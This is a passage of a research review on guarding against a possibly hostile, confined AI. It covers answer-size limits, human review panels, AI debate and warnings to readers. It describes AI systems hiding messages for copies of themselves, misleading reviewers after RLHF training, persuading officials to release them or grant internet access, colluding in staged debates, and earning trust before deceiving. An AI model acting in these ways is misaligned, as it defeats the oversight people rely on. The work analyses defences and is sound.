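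The discussion also produced some good uses for answers of only a few bits. The operator could ask which ten of 200 lines of research deserve more money. The answer would take 55 bits. Or the AI could choose one of ten vaccines and one of twelve intervals between doses. That makes 120 possible answers, or about 7 bits, and researchers would still run a clinical trial before giving the vaccine to everyone. If the AI is hostile, the harm is mainly a wasted trial. The small number of bits is only part of what makes these examples safe, because people can also check the result.

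### When a small leak does great harm

*A Note on the Strategic Confinement Problem* (Schroeder de Witt, 2026) makes a more general case against relying on a bit limit. It starts from Lampson's leaky bill and the advice to reduce any leak that can't be removed. That advice makes sense for an ordinary program, which wouldn't favour one part of the customer's records over another when it leaks. A strategic program would look for the most damaging fact and send only that.

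Suppose the records run to a million bits and the bill can leak one. That sounds like excellent protection. But if the one bit reveals whether the customer is about to go bankrupt, the program's owner may not need anything else. The two of them don't have to agree beforehand on what the bit means if the same question would strike both as the obvious one. Economists call such an obvious meeting point a Schelling point. Schroeder de Witt concludes that a limit on the information that gets out need not limit the harm that follows. He allows that it does so if at least one of three conditions holds:

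- The sender is not strategic, so it won't pick out the most harmful fact.
- The sender and the receiver have too little in common to settle on the same harmful fact without discussing it.
- The remaining capacity is smaller than the information in the most harmful fact available to them.

The last condition is easy to meet when the harm depends on a long message. If a weapon design takes 3,000 bits, a limit of 40 bits in total is enough to protect it. The condition is very hard to meet when the harm depends on a single yes or no. That answer carries 1 bit if yes and no are equally likely, and only about 0.08 bits on average if yes has a 1% chance. Keeping the leak below that means removing practically all of it.

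The second condition offers the most hope for confining an AI, because a stranger who happens to read an answer about salt doesn't expect its wording to carry a hidden meaning. But in Dineen and colleagues' weather test, fresh copies of GPT-5.6 Sol arrived at the same code without practice. They knew there was a code to guess, which a copy in the outside world might not, but the result suggests that a developer can't rely on this condition when the likely decoder is another copy of the AI.

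Schroeder de Witt's paper makes an argument but reports no experiment showing how often strategic models would behave this way. It is also about passing secrets to a partner rather than changing readers' minds. Still, the same reasoning applies to a direct answer. If the official asks whether to give the AI internet access and does whatever it advises, a single bit, yes or no, can be enough to cause all the harm. Templates, length limits and rewriting would not change that bit.

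A list can limit harm directly, provided that people examine what would happen if the AI chose the worst item on it. The worst item may be tolerable if the list contains vaccines that still have to go through a trial, but it may not be if the decision is about internet access, in which case the official shouldn't let the AI decide at all. People can examine four options this way, but not the trillion combinations that 20 such answers allow, unless somebody checks each answer before asking for the next.

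## Having people check an answer before anyone acts on it

Human review means people other than the questioner check an answer before anyone acts on it. Unlike a list or a template, it leaves the AI free to write at length, so the cook still gets a full paragraph about salt and the official still gets a risk assessment with its reasons. It puts the burden on the reviewers, who need time and knowledge and have to read what the AI wrote.

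Reviewers can catch false claims most easily, because they can look up a claim even if they don't know the subject. One-sided selection is harder to catch, because the reviewer has to know what is missing. For example, a risk assessment that describes nine benefits of internet access and leaves out the Hugging Face break-in may contain no false sentence. A flawed plan falls somewhere in between, depending on whether anyone can test it or work through it step by step.

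No reviewer can detect a well-hidden message, like those in GPT-5.6 Sol's summaries. Review therefore protects only against harm that people can read, and a developer who is worried about hidden messages also needs to limit the form of answers.

### One more person to persuade

The main objection to review is that a text that can mislead the questioner may mislead the reviewer too. Training can unintentionally make this more likely. Developers commonly train models on human approval. People rate answers, a program learns to predict the ratings, and the model learns to write answers that the program scores highly. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, trained small models in roughly this way to answer questions about long passages and to write computer programs. They then gave 35 experienced readers three minutes to judge each answer, and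 gave 10 student programmers ten minutes to judge each program.

| Task and source of the reward | Wrong outputs approved before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Questions, ratings of similar answers | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Questions, general ratings of chatbots | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs, two simple tests like those evaluators write | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The models hardly got better at the tasks. They learned to defend wrong answers with invented or selectively quoted evidence, and to write tangled programs that passed every test the evaluators thought of. The evaluators tried at least as hard as before. When Wen and colleagues rewarded a model for being correct instead of for seeming correct, it misled people far less often. These models are old and the evaluators had little time, but a developer who feeds reviewers' verdicts back into training today would also be teaching the AI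 to get past its reviewers.

Whether adding reviewers makes matters worse depends on what each of them can do. Suppose an AI has a 20% chance of persuading any one official to release it, about the share of voters who switched sides after one open conversation about basic income. With three officials, any of whom can release it alone, its chance of getting out is

1 − 0.8³ ≈ 49%

If all three have to agree, and each judges independently, the chance is

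0.2³ = 0.8%

The same three people can be a serious weakness or a good safeguard. The second figure is optimistic, since an argument that works on one official may well work on colleagues with the same training and outlook, but the true figure can't be above 20%.

In a stricter arrangement, one group reads the full answer and reports which claims it could confirm, and someone who never sees the AI's prose makes the decision. The AI would then have to persuade the decision-maker through other people's words, and nobody who had read its answer could act alone. The hostile textbook that researchers rewrite for one another also puts other people's words between the AI and the reader.

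### Giving reviewers the claims without the conversation

Reviewers also don't have to talk to the AI. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026), people answered 30 questions about science, logic and probability, then discussed five of them with an adviser. For some people this was a chatbot that always argued for the right answer, and for others it was one that always argued for the wrong answer. When people learned the correct answer after each conversation, they came to follow the reliable chatbot 67% of the time and the unreliable one 21% of the time. Without that feedback, the chatbot that was always wrong persuaded them 48% of the time, and the one that was always right persuaded them 38% of the time. Evidently, people could tell little from the conversations alone about which kind of adviser they had.

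Conversations were also much more persuasive than a bare statement of the correct answer, such as "The correct answer is A". This favours keeping reviewers out of the chat, where the AI can flatter them. Flattery was the tactic most closely associated with success. The comparison is loose, though, because a bare statement contains no claims to check. Hackenburg and colleagues' fixed messages had most of the persuasive effect of a conversation, so a reviewer who reads the AI's full argument is still exposed to most of its influence.

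Because feedback helps reviewers, an organisation could plant answers with known flaws among the real ones and afterwards tell the reviewers which ones they missed.

*Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2025) examines what reviewers should see. People judged whether sentences written by Google's Gemini were accurate, with varying help from an AI fact-checker. On the 280 sentences for which the fact-checker had low confidence, people working alone judged 69.3% correctly. Those who saw the web pages and quotations it had found, but not its conclusions, judged 73.3% correctly. Adding its reasoning and verdict produced no reliable gain over working alone, because people then followed it when it was wrong.

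Showing people only the evidence raised their accuracy from 71.3% to 79.3% when the fact-checker was right, and did not lower it when the fact-checker was wrong. But this fact-checker was trying to be accurate. A hostile AI would choose quotations to mislead, so people reviewing its answers should find their own sources. Reviewers may also improve with practice. In a later round, people from the same pool judged 82.7% of the full set correctly without help, up from 75.1%. By then the evidence no longer helped them, and seeing the verdict along with the AI's reasoning and stated confidence made them less accurate.

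Looking things up doesn't fully solve the problem either. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, let people research a model's answers online, and found that they became more confident in the answers even when these were wrong. People who start a search with an answer in mind tend to find support for it. In another of their experiments, 192 people questioned a chatbot about law, medicine and the grammar of an invented language, knowing that it was usually right. Their final answers were correct 71% of the time, compared with 75% for the chatbot alone. People who had first read arguments for both possible answers didn't do reliably better overall, but they did better on the questions the chatbot got wrong, which are the ones that matter when reviewing an untrusted AI.

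### Five readers and a shared blind spot

Few people notice a slant unaided. In Salvi and colleagues' bookshop, 22% of customers reported any bias when the chatbot was pushing sponsored books. Reviewers would be looking for bias and should do better, but suppose that each has the same 22% chance of noticing a slanted answer. If five of them read it independently, the chance that at least one notices is

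1 − 0.78⁵ ≈ 71%

When the chatbot tried to hide its aim, only 14.6% of Salvi and colleagues' customers noticed anything, and the same calculation gives 55%.

An objection from a single reader can also be a false alarm. About 12% of people using the ordinary search page reported bias too, and the books they named were sponsored barely more often than chance would predict. If each reviewer wrongly objected to 12% of honest answers, a panel of five would raise at least one objection to 47% of them, so someone has to examine the objections before they block an answer.

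The 71% also assumes that the readers miss different things. Let *s* be the share of slants that none of the five can see, perhaps because they all trained in the same field. Each reader still notices 22% of slants overall, so each must notice 0.22 / (1 − *s*) of the remainder. The panel's chance of catching a slant is then

(1 − *s*) × [1 − (1 − 0.22 / (1 − *s*))⁵]

| Slants that all five readers miss | Chance that at least one reader notices |
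|---|---|
| None | 71% |
| A quarter | 62% |
| Half | 47% |
| 78% | 22% |

In the last row, all five reviewers notice the same slants, so four of them add nothing. Even that row holds only if the AI doesn't know what its reviewers overlook. An AI that knew would write only slants they overlook, and the chance of catching one would be zero.

People on real panels make some of the same mistakes. In Jain and colleagues' first round, individual raters were right 75.1% of the time, and a majority vote of about five or six of them was right 80.6% of the time. The vote should have reached about 90% if their errors had been independent, but some sentences were hard for everyone.

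*SLMJury* (2026), which tested panels of AI judges, gives a formula for the problem. If *K* judges have errors with an average correlation of *ρ*, the variance of their combined error is proportional to

[1 + (*K* − 1)*ρ*] / *K*

Five uncorrelated judges reduce the variance to a fifth, but five judges with a correlation of 0.5 reduce it only to three-fifths, about as much as 1.7 independent judges would. The best panel of three AI judges was right 89.61% of the time, only 0.06 percentage points more than the best single judge.

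Giving every reviewer the same AI assistant could make their judgments correlated. In a trial described in *Peer review should constrain evaluative authority* (2026), four people read the same AI-written critique of a research paper, then rated the paper 5, 5, 5 and 6. Its original reviewers had given it 3, 6, 6 and 8. A trial with one paper and four raters is too small to prove much, but the agreement could easily reflect the shared critique more than the paper's quality. A panel will probably catch more problems if its members come from different professions, search for their own sources and record their verdicts before conferring.

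### Letting a second AI argue the other side

In a debate, two AI models defend opposite answers and a person decides between them. If the person can't tell what one answer omits, the opposing model might point it out. The hope is that exposing a lie is easier than defending it.

*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) gave early support to this idea. Human judges answered questions about science-fiction stories that only the AI models could read. Judges who heard a debate between two models were right 88% of the time, compared with 78% for those who questioned a single AI adviser assigned to argue for either the right or the wrong answer, and 60% for those with no help. In tests with AI judges, making the single adviser more persuasive lowered accuracy, but making both debaters more persuasive raised it. The conditions were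 favourable because software confirmed which quotations came from the story, so debaters could not pass off invented ones as verified.

Later experiments moved to subjects on which people already had opinions. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025), 68 people, half of them sceptical of mainstream views about COVID-19, judged factual claims about the disease. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) used little-known developments in science and technology, with 507 judges across all its experiments.

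| Experiment | Accuracy with one AI adviser | Accuracy with a debate |
|---|---|---|
| Khan and colleagues, stories | 78% | 88% |
| Rahman and colleagues, COVID-19 | 61.4% before, 60.0% after | 63.2% before, 70.1% after |
| Carro and colleagues, science and technology | 51.3% before, 48.8% after | 41.3% before, 57.6% after |

Part of the last gain may be luck, because the debate group happened to start well below the 50% expected from guessing. The results for single advisers are more worrying for ordinary review. When Rahman and colleagues' adviser argued for a falsehood to judges who had started with the right answer, only 49.3% of the judgments were still right at the end. A reviewer who checks an answer by asking the same AI to explain it is in much the same position as those judges.

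Carro and colleagues also compared ways of combining several judges, which is the closest evidence on splitting a decision between people. After a debate, individual judges were right 61.3% of the time. Small groups that voted were right 62.5% of the time, or 65.3% when more confident judges' votes counted for more. Discussing the question after the debate did not improve accuracy, which was 63.0% before the discussion and 62.2% after it. So separate votes are at least as good as a group discussion, and they give one persuaded member less chance to persuade the others.

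Rhetoric can still sway people's verdicts when AIs debate. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026), 369 people read and judged AI debates about who had committed the crime in a detective story. In most debates, one side used extra length, jargon, faulty logic or an emphasis on early information. These tricks moved verdicts 8.6 percentage points towards the side that used them, whether or not it was right. Only 30% of judges could identify the side using the trick. They chose that side 48% of the time, compared with 63% for the other judges.

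Judges who explained their verdict by pointing to physical evidence were right 77% of the time, compared with 46% for those who relied on other things, such as motive. Better judges may look at physical evidence anyway, so this doesn't prove that telling reviewers to do so would help, but trying it would take little effort. Judges were also right more often when the side accusing the real culprit spoke first (63% compared with 41%). But Liu and colleagues used only four stories and kept the speaking order fixed within each, so differences between the stories may explain the gap.

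All of these debaters followed instructions to disagree. Two copies of a hostile AI might stage a debate and let the worse answer win. This is Yudkowsky's objection to Christiano's protocol, applied to a different setting. A different, more trusted model could argue the other side, but it may be too weak to find the flaw.

### Reviewers who get tired or defer to the machine

An AI in daily use produces far more text than a reviewer reads in an experiment. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes how repeated requests for approval wear people down until they approve by reflex, and how reviewers can lose the skills they need to notice errors. A related problem is automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output and discount evidence against it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites an experiment in which 2,784 people checked labels suggested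 by an AI and were less likely to correct its mistakes when doing so took extra effort. A review form that needs one click to approve and a written explanation to reject therefore favours approval.

Automation bias may be weaker among professionals. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found it and four that did not. Many of the nine used paid online workers on tasks they had no stake in, such as guessing whether a criminal would reoffend. All four that found no bias tested experts on their own kind of work. So a pharmacist checking the cook's answer is likely to be a better reviewer than these experiments suggest, at least early in the day.

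AI critics can help keep a reviewer's attention on the details. In *Multimodal Judges Flag, Humans Decide* (2026), a handful of reviewers checked AI-made video advertisements for mistakes in how they showed the product. Working alone, they marked an average of 26% of scenes as wrong, and one reviewer's attention faded. When AI judges' findings were on the screen, the majority verdict marked 58% of scenes in the same advertisements as wrong. The median review time also rose from 2.9 to 4.1 minutes. The critics' real benefit is probably smaller than the difference between 26% and 58%, because the comparison is between an average and a majority verdict, and some of the extra marks may reflect deference to the AI judges.

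Reviewers also need to be able to say when they can't tell whether an answer is right. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) reports that AI advice makes people less willing to admit they don't know, even when the advice is wrong and they are paid for accuracy. An organisation could make "not confirmed" a normal verdict that keeps an answer from being used, without requiring the reviewer to prove it false.

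A hostile AI could also earn trust by answering well, then deceive people when something important came up. In Jones and colleagues' first experiment, chatbots that had been right in four conversations were still persuasive when they argued for a false answer in the fifth. A good record therefore justifies less caution only if the AI has no reason to save its deception for later.

### When there is no right answer to check against

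In all these experiments, somebody knew the right answer or at least what counted as a mistake. Much of the advice people want can't be checked that way. A reviewer can confirm how many break-ins a risk assessment should have mentioned, and can compare its forecasts with other people's. But whether the benefits of giving the AI internet access are worth the risk is partly a value judgement, and the reviewer has little to check the answer against except their own opinion, which the AI may already have changed.

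Making a decision before reading the AI's answer can help. Jain and colleagues cite earlier research in which people relied less on an AI's advice if they had to make their own decision first. An official who writes down a decision and the reasons for it can later see what the answer changed. If a new fact changed the decision, somebody can check that fact. If the official can't name such a fact, the change may have come from emphasis or rhetoric, and a colleague who hasn't read the answer should review the decision.

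Reviewers can also ask who gains from the advice. An answer telling a lonely person to rely on the chatbot instead of friends may contain no factual error, but it benefits the chatbot, and a reviewer can find that suspicious without deciding what a good life is. For the most dangerous decisions, an organisation could rule in advance that nothing the AI writes counts as a reason to give it more access. Reviewers would then not have to rebut the AI's argument, however good it seemed.

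## Warning and training the reader

Most people who ask an AI for advice have nobody to check the answer, so any protection has to come from how they read it. Psychologists have worked on two ways to prepare readers. The simpler one is to warn them that someone may be trying to persuade them. The other is to have them practise on weak examples of manipulation, in the hope that they will cope better with strong ones.

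### Forewarning and inoculation

Orchinik and Rand based their warning about chatbots on the idea that people resist persuasion once they recognise an intention to persuade them. For example, a shopper who learns that a friendly stranger is a salesman starts to wonder what the stranger has left out. They cite persuasion knowledge theory, which Marian Friestad and Peter Wright set out in 1994, for this idea.

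Inoculation also helps people prepare answers to misleading arguments. *From Diagnosis to Inoculation* (Komissarov, 2026) traces the idea to William McGuire, who compared it to vaccination in 1961. People first meet a weakened argument against something they believe, realise that the belief is open to attack, and prepare answers before they meet the argument at full strength. A leaflet for the cook might mention the claim that doctors exaggerate the danger of salt, and then explain what is wrong with it. According to Komissarov, this kind of leaflet protects people better than one that only lists good reasons for taking blood-pressure tablets. A 2010 review of the experiments also found some protection against arguments that the training had not covered, which matters if nobody can predict what a hostile AI will say.

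More recent training teaches people about manipulation techniques instead of particular arguments. In the game *Bad News*, players produce misinformation. Researchers also ran 90-second YouTube ads about tricks such as scapegoating and false choices, which reached about 5.4 million people at roughly $0.05 a view. Viewers became better at identifying manipulative content.

Learning to spot manipulation doesn't always improve judgement. *AI Watchdog* (Poonsiriwong, Lertsutthiwong and colleagues, 2026) describes five studies with 7,286 people in which training against emotional manipulation helped people identify it, but they got better at telling true claims from false ones only if the researchers also prompted them to think about accuracy. More encouragingly, a review of 33 experiments with 37,075 people found better judgement without a general rise in distrust. But most of this research used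 posts and videos, which can't adapt when a reader objects.

Neither warning nor training readers stops a concealed message meant for a decoder. For example, a cook who has learned to distrust one-sided arguments will find none in sound advice about lemon juice, and will still pass on the answer with the message hidden in it. A rule against republishing the AI's answers might stop the message, but it would work equally well with untrained readers.

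### A short warning before the conversation

Orchinik and Rand ran two experiments with 3,208 Americans. Some participants first read a short warning that AI models can sound confident without being accurate or balanced, may have motives beyond giving information, and "can be 'prompted' to persuade or manipulate." Everyone then had at least three exchanges with a model meant to change their mind about a political topic, and answered the same questions before and after.

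In the first experiment, 1,992 people discussed housing policy with GPT-4.1, which used either facts or emotional appeals. The researchers measured the AI's effect by combining answers to four questions about housing with a choice of which of two charities should receive $100. The warning reduced the effect by 1.8 points on a 100-point scale. In the second experiment, 1,216 people discussed one of 15 political questions with Grok 4.5. The same warning reduced the shift in their views by 3.2 points, which narrowly missed the usual standard of statistical significance. A longer version, which also disclosed the side the AI would take, reduced the shift by 3.5 points and narrowly met that standard.

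Taken together, the warnings cut belief change by 48.1%, with a 95% confidence interval of 36.8% to 59.5%. Orchinik and Rand found no sign that the reduction depended on the topic or on whether the AI used facts or emotions. General trust in AI fell by 0.8 points out of 100, a drop that could easily be due to chance.

The shifts were modest, so halving them made a difference of only about 2 points on average. But the percentage may understate the warning's protection. The AI usually argued against a person's initial view, and people who give an extreme answer once tend to give a milder one the next time, even if nobody has argued with them. Some of the movement may therefore have had nothing to do with the AI, in which case the warning removed more than half of the actual persuasion. Orchinik and Rand acknowledge that the before-to-after change is not a clean measure of persuasion, although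 the comparison between warned and unwarned people is fair.

Telling readers which side the AI was on made no detectable difference. This helps anyone protecting readers from an AI whose aims are unknown, because they can still give the general warning.

### Alerts that name the tactic and the aim

A reader who is warned at the start of a conversation can forget the warning by the fifth reply. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (Smith, Eslami and colleagues, 2026) tested an interface that keeps warning people as they talk. The 488 participants each asked for advice on an everyday topic from a chatbot with a harmful hidden aim, adapted from Shen and colleagues' experiment. For example, if someone asked about managing money, the chatbot might nudge them towards high-risk decisions.

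Half the participants used an ordinary chat window. The others used DISARM, which interrupted them after the third reply with a notice that the chatbot could be manipulative. From then on, a small tag under each manipulative reply labelled the pressure it applied as emotional, cognitive or social. Clicking the reply highlighted the relevant phrase, named the tactic, and described the hidden aim it might serve.

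People without DISARM moved 15.3 points out of 100 towards the harmful belief, while people with it moved 3.3 points, or 78% less. The difference is 0.50 standard deviations, somewhat larger than the 0.35 to 0.43 that the 2010 review found for older forewarnings and inoculation. DISARM users also thought much less of the chatbot's honesty and intentions. Their plans to act on its advice changed too, but less than their opinion of it did.

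However, the chatbot chose at most one tactic and one hidden aim before each reply, and the interface displayed that choice, so DISARM didn't have to detect anything. A hostile AI wouldn't supply this information. Smith and colleagues had tried a detector that read only the conversation, but abandoned it. Two of the researchers labelled 100 replies by hand and agreed with each other only moderately (0.35 to 0.49, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). The detector's agreement with them was between 0.01 and 0.11. The 78% therefore measures how people respond to correct, specific information about a hidden aim. A real product would probably protect them less.

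### Alerts from a detector that sees only the conversation

A detector may not need labels as precise as DISARM's, which came from a list of 17 tactics and five aims, because it is easier to notice that a reply is pushing the reader than to say exactly how. Poonsiriwong and colleagues built a detector that looks for five broad patterns, including flattery and favouritism towards a brand, and shows its alerts through an animated dog. They asked 150 people to plan a trip and research a work presentation with a chatbot whose replies included these patterns. People followed 71.7% of the recommendations the chatbot was steering them towards when they saw no alerts, and 53.7% when they did.

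Making people type a response to each alert didn't improve on this. They followed 63.0% of the recommendations, which is not reliably different from the rate without alerts. Two other groups learned about the patterns beforehand and got no reliable benefit either. With only about 30 people in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate benefit, so it is weak evidence against training in advance. Text-only detection also helped in a second experiment. *LLM Wardens* (Wachowiak, Blain and colleagues, 2026) reports that private advice from another model cut a manipulative chatbot's success rate from 65.4% to 30.4%.

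People in these experiments often resisted without being able to say what they were resisting. Four-fifths of Poonsiriwong and colleagues' participants never flagged a manipulative reply. The alerts didn't reliably make them flag more, even though they followed fewer of the recommendations. DISARM users disputed the chatbot's claims about six times as often as they questioned its motives. Asking people only whether they noticed manipulation could therefore miss much of the benefit of a warning.

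### Training by playing the part of a language model

*Train Yourself as an LLM* (Fan, Ge and colleagues, 2026) tested a lesson of about 15 minutes in which people act as a language model in training. They predict the next word in a sentence, imitate model answers, and then pick which of two answers would earn the higher reward. They also see examples of manipulative text and write persuasive messages about losing weight, which makes the lesson partly an inoculation. A comparison group watched a video about the history of AI.

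The 274 participants then each talked to one of three chatbots. One asked for a donation to Save the Children, one tried to get money out of them for no particular cause, and one recommended hotels and favoured those marked "Featured". The odds that a chatbot succeeded were 42% lower among people who had taken the lesson.

A 42% fall in the odds of paying means a smaller percentage fall in the number of people who pay. In the comparison group, 32.4% of those who met the chatbot with no cause agreed to pay it, which is odds of 0.324 / 0.676 ≈ 0.48. If the lesson worked equally well against each chatbot, it would have cut these odds to about 0.28, or 22% of people, stopping about a third of the payments. The estimate is very uncertain, since the true reduction in odds could plausibly be anywhere from 4% to 65%. Participants also knew that no real money would change hands.

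It isn't clear why the lesson worked. People who took it said they understood AI better, but those with a better understanding were no harder to persuade. Trust in AI fell by similar amounts in both groups. Practice with manipulative messages may have helped, or the lesson may just have reminded people that chatbots can manipulate them. If it was just a reminder, the warning that Orchinik and Rand used would do the same thing much more quickly.

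Komissarov argues for more demanding training, in which students rely on an AI, get caught out by its mistakes, and learn from the embarrassment. The argument fits inoculation theory, but so far the only evidence for the training is informal classroom observation.

### Labels that made little difference

Lawmakers have often proposed the simpler measure of labelling AI-written text. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025) tested such labels on 1,601 Americans. Each person read a message by GPT-4o in favour of one of four policies, such as letting colleges pay student-athletes. The researchers attributed the message to an expert AI model or a human policy expert, or named no author.

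The messages moved people by an average of 9.7 points out of 100. Those labelled as AI-written moved people 0.1 points more than those with no label. The label could plausibly have reduced persuasion by up to 1.7 points, or about 18%, but the experiment rules out anything like the halving that Orchinik and Rand found. Nearly everyone who saw the AI label believed it, so disbelief doesn't explain the result. Some people may not have needed the label, since 31% of those who saw no label assumed that an AI had written the message.

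Earlier findings were mixed. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a survey of the field, describes an experiment in which people found arguments significantly less persuasive when a label attributed them to an AI instead of a human. Gallegos and colleagues suggest that labels may have had unusually little effect on their own messages because these relied on evidence and logic, which people find credible whatever the source. A label might do more to weaken a message built on personal stories. Their experiment dates from July 2024, and attitudes to AI may have changed since.

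The warning and "Sponsored" labels in Salvi and colleagues' bookshop also made no reliable difference to what customers chose. *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users’ Attitudes on Societal Issues* reports two experiments, with 2,582 people in all, in which an AI suggested slanted ways to complete sentences as people wrote about public issues. Their views moved towards the positions the suggestions favoured, and a warning about the AI's bias did not reduce this shift, whether people saw it before or after writing.

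### Why some notices work and others don't

These experiments measured different things, so the percentages in the table are only roughly comparable.

| Experiment | What people learned | What they had to judge | Change in the AI's influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smith and colleagues | The tactic and hidden aim of a reply | Everyday advice | Down 78% |
| Orchinik and Rand | The AI may be trying to persuade them | Political questions | Down 48% |
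| Poonsiriwong and colleagues, alerts only | A reply looks manipulative | Travel and work choices | Down 25% |
| Gallegos and colleagues | An AI wrote the message | Policies | None detected |
| Salvi and colleagues | The chatbot will promote some books | Books | None detected |

One possible explanation is that a warning helps if it names a motive, but not if it only names the source. Someone who learns that an AI wrote a message still doesn't know what the message is for. DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026) made a similar comparison within one experiment in *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*. Before people talked to ChatGPT, some read that AI systems may be biased despite their designers' efforts, and others read that ChatGPT leaned towards the political party they opposed. The notice about party bias made people significantly harder to persuade than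 the general one.

Telling people about an AI's motive isn't always enough, however. The bookshop's customers knew that the chatbot would promote certain books, and more than half of them still chose one. The warnings about slanted writing suggestions also described the AI's bias. The influence there came partly from people putting the AI's ideas into their own writing, and people may find it harder to discount an argument they have written down themselves.

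The difference between opinions and purchases doesn't explain much about when warnings work. Warnings might protect opinions better, since the bookshop experiment tested a purchase and Orchinik and Rand tested opinions. But Poonsiriwong and colleagues' alerts changed people's choices, Fan and colleagues' lesson reduced payments, and the people who ignored the warning about writing suggestions were forming opinions.

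A better guess is that a warning works when people already have a view or a default choice they can keep. Most of Orchinik and Rand's participants started with a view that the AI argued against, so a warned person could keep it. Someone can refuse when a chatbot asks for money. A customer facing thousands of unfamiliar books has no such default, and the chatbot is the main source of information about the alternatives. Gallegos and colleagues deliberately chose policies on which few people had firm views. This explanation fits the alerts about travel choices less well, because the people who saw them probably had no settled plans either. Researchers could test it by comparing how much a warning helps people who start with a firm view and those who start undecided.

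If the guess is right, warnings should help the official who decides whether to give a confined AI internet access, because the official can always refuse. They would be less useful to the cook, who didn't know any salt substitutes and so asked for some.

### Whether warned readers also reject good advice

A warning that made people ignore everything an AI wrote would stop all persuasion, including the useful kind. To measure how much useful persuasion warnings prevent, DiGiuseppe and Robison had ChatGPT talk to 2,144 Americans about economic beliefs that most academic economists reject, such as the belief that rent control increases the supply of affordable housing. They told the model to persuade people without making anything up. The strongest warning of political bias made the conversations 28% less effective at correcting these beliefs. Among people who had strongly held the mistaken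 belief, 34.4% of those who received no warning gave it up completely, compared with 22.1% of those who received the strongest one.

The warned participants stayed engaged, writing more and arguing more. That would be a good response to a manipulative AI, but here it helped them keep a mistaken belief. They also trusted AI in general slightly less afterwards, an effect that Orchinik and Rand's warning did not reliably produce. A warning that appeals to party loyalty probably gives people a reason to reject whatever the AI tells them, whereas a warning about selective evidence gives them something to check.

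The lesson in playing a language model seems to have had a similar drawback. Fan and colleagues report that all three chatbots were less successful after it, including the one collecting for Save the Children. There were some signs of better judgement. People who agreed to donate pledged more after the lesson ($71.81 compared with $62.54), and those who gave in to the chatbot with no charitable cause paid less ($43.18 compared with $60.82). But these figures cover only the people who paid, so the differences could come from who was left in each group. Labels may be worse still, since The Debrief describes research in which disclosing AI involvement made correct information less credible and misinformation more credible.

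Whether the cost is worth paying depends on how often the AI is manipulative. In Wachowiak and colleagues' experiment, alerts lowered the success of manipulative chatbots by 35.0 percentage points and that of honest ones by 8.6. Let *m* be the share of conversations that are manipulative, and suppose that losing good advice is as bad as following harmful advice. The alerts break even when

35.0 × *m* = 8.6 × (1 − *m*)

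which gives *m* ≈ 20%. Few consumer products are likely to manipulate people in a fifth of their conversations, so constant alerts would do more harm than good for most users. The calculation changes for an AI that people have reason to distrust. If following its harmful advice is a hundred times worse than missing its good advice, alerts are worthwhile once about one conversation in 400 is manipulative.

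A general suspicion of AI might save the cook from sodium bromide, but it might also lead the cook to ignore a correct caution about potassium and kidney disease. The wording of a warning could help. *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition* (Vicente and Matute, 2026) found that people doing a medical task followed fewer incorrect suggestions when they saw the AI's error rate than when they saw its accuracy rate, even though both give the same information.

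### How long the protection might last

Orchinik and Rand, Smith and colleagues, and Fan and colleagues all measured their results in the same session as the warning or lesson, so nobody knows how quickly the protection fades. The persuasion itself can last. In Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments, more than a third of the effect of a political conversation with GPT-4o remained after a month.

A warning's effect needs to last only for one conversation, because a developer can show the warning again in the next. But people stop noticing warnings they see every day. Poonsiriwong and colleagues cite research showing that changing a warning's appearance slows this down, and that people ignore a warning less often if it doesn't interrupt a task. The effect of training has to last much longer, because people won't take a 15-minute lesson before each question. Training may need regular refreshers,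 but the experiments don't show how often.

Warning people afterwards looks like a poor substitute. It didn't help those who had already written with the slanted assistant, and most of the bookshop customers who wanted to keep their book still wanted to keep it after learning that the shop had been promoting certain titles.

### A more capable or more patient persuader

Orchinik and Rand's warning worked against models from two companies, which is mildly reassuring. But if it removes about half of any persuasive effect, a more persuasive model will still move people more. Hackenburg and colleagues estimated that their most persuasive combination of settings moved people by 15.9 points. Halving that leaves about 8 points, not far below the 9.4 points for an average conversation without a warning. Warnings would then offset some of the progress in AI persuasion without stopping it.

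Even a partial reduction is valuable when combined with other defences. In the earlier example of three officials who judge independently and must all agree, a warning that halved each official's 20% chance of being persuaded would reduce the AI's chance of release from 0.8% to 0.1%. However, the experiments measured average changes in belief, and halving the average change wouldn't necessarily halve the chance of persuading any particular official.

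A capable AI might also try to exploit the warning. It could start by admitting that AI models can be biased, give a few weak arguments for the other side, and praise the official for being careful. The researchers don't report telling their chatbots to do anything like this, so the experiments can't show whether the warnings would still work against such tactics. Smith and colleagues' chatbot did back off whenever a participant resisted, and DISARM still worked, but DISARM had access to the chatbot's plans.

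A patient AI may be harder to defend against than a clever one. Suppose the AI gives good advice for a year while the same warning appears above every answer. The official will learn that the warning is usually wrong, and may ignore it on the day it is right. An organisation might keep its reviewers alert by planting a few answers with known flaws, which would give the official occasional proof that the warning deserves attention.

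Smith and colleagues raise a related worry, that people may think it is safe to keep talking to an AI because the interface points out manipulation. They suggest the safest response will sometimes be to switch to another AI, ask a person, or stop. Their participants had to send at least seven messages, so the experiment couldn't show how many would have left after the first alert.
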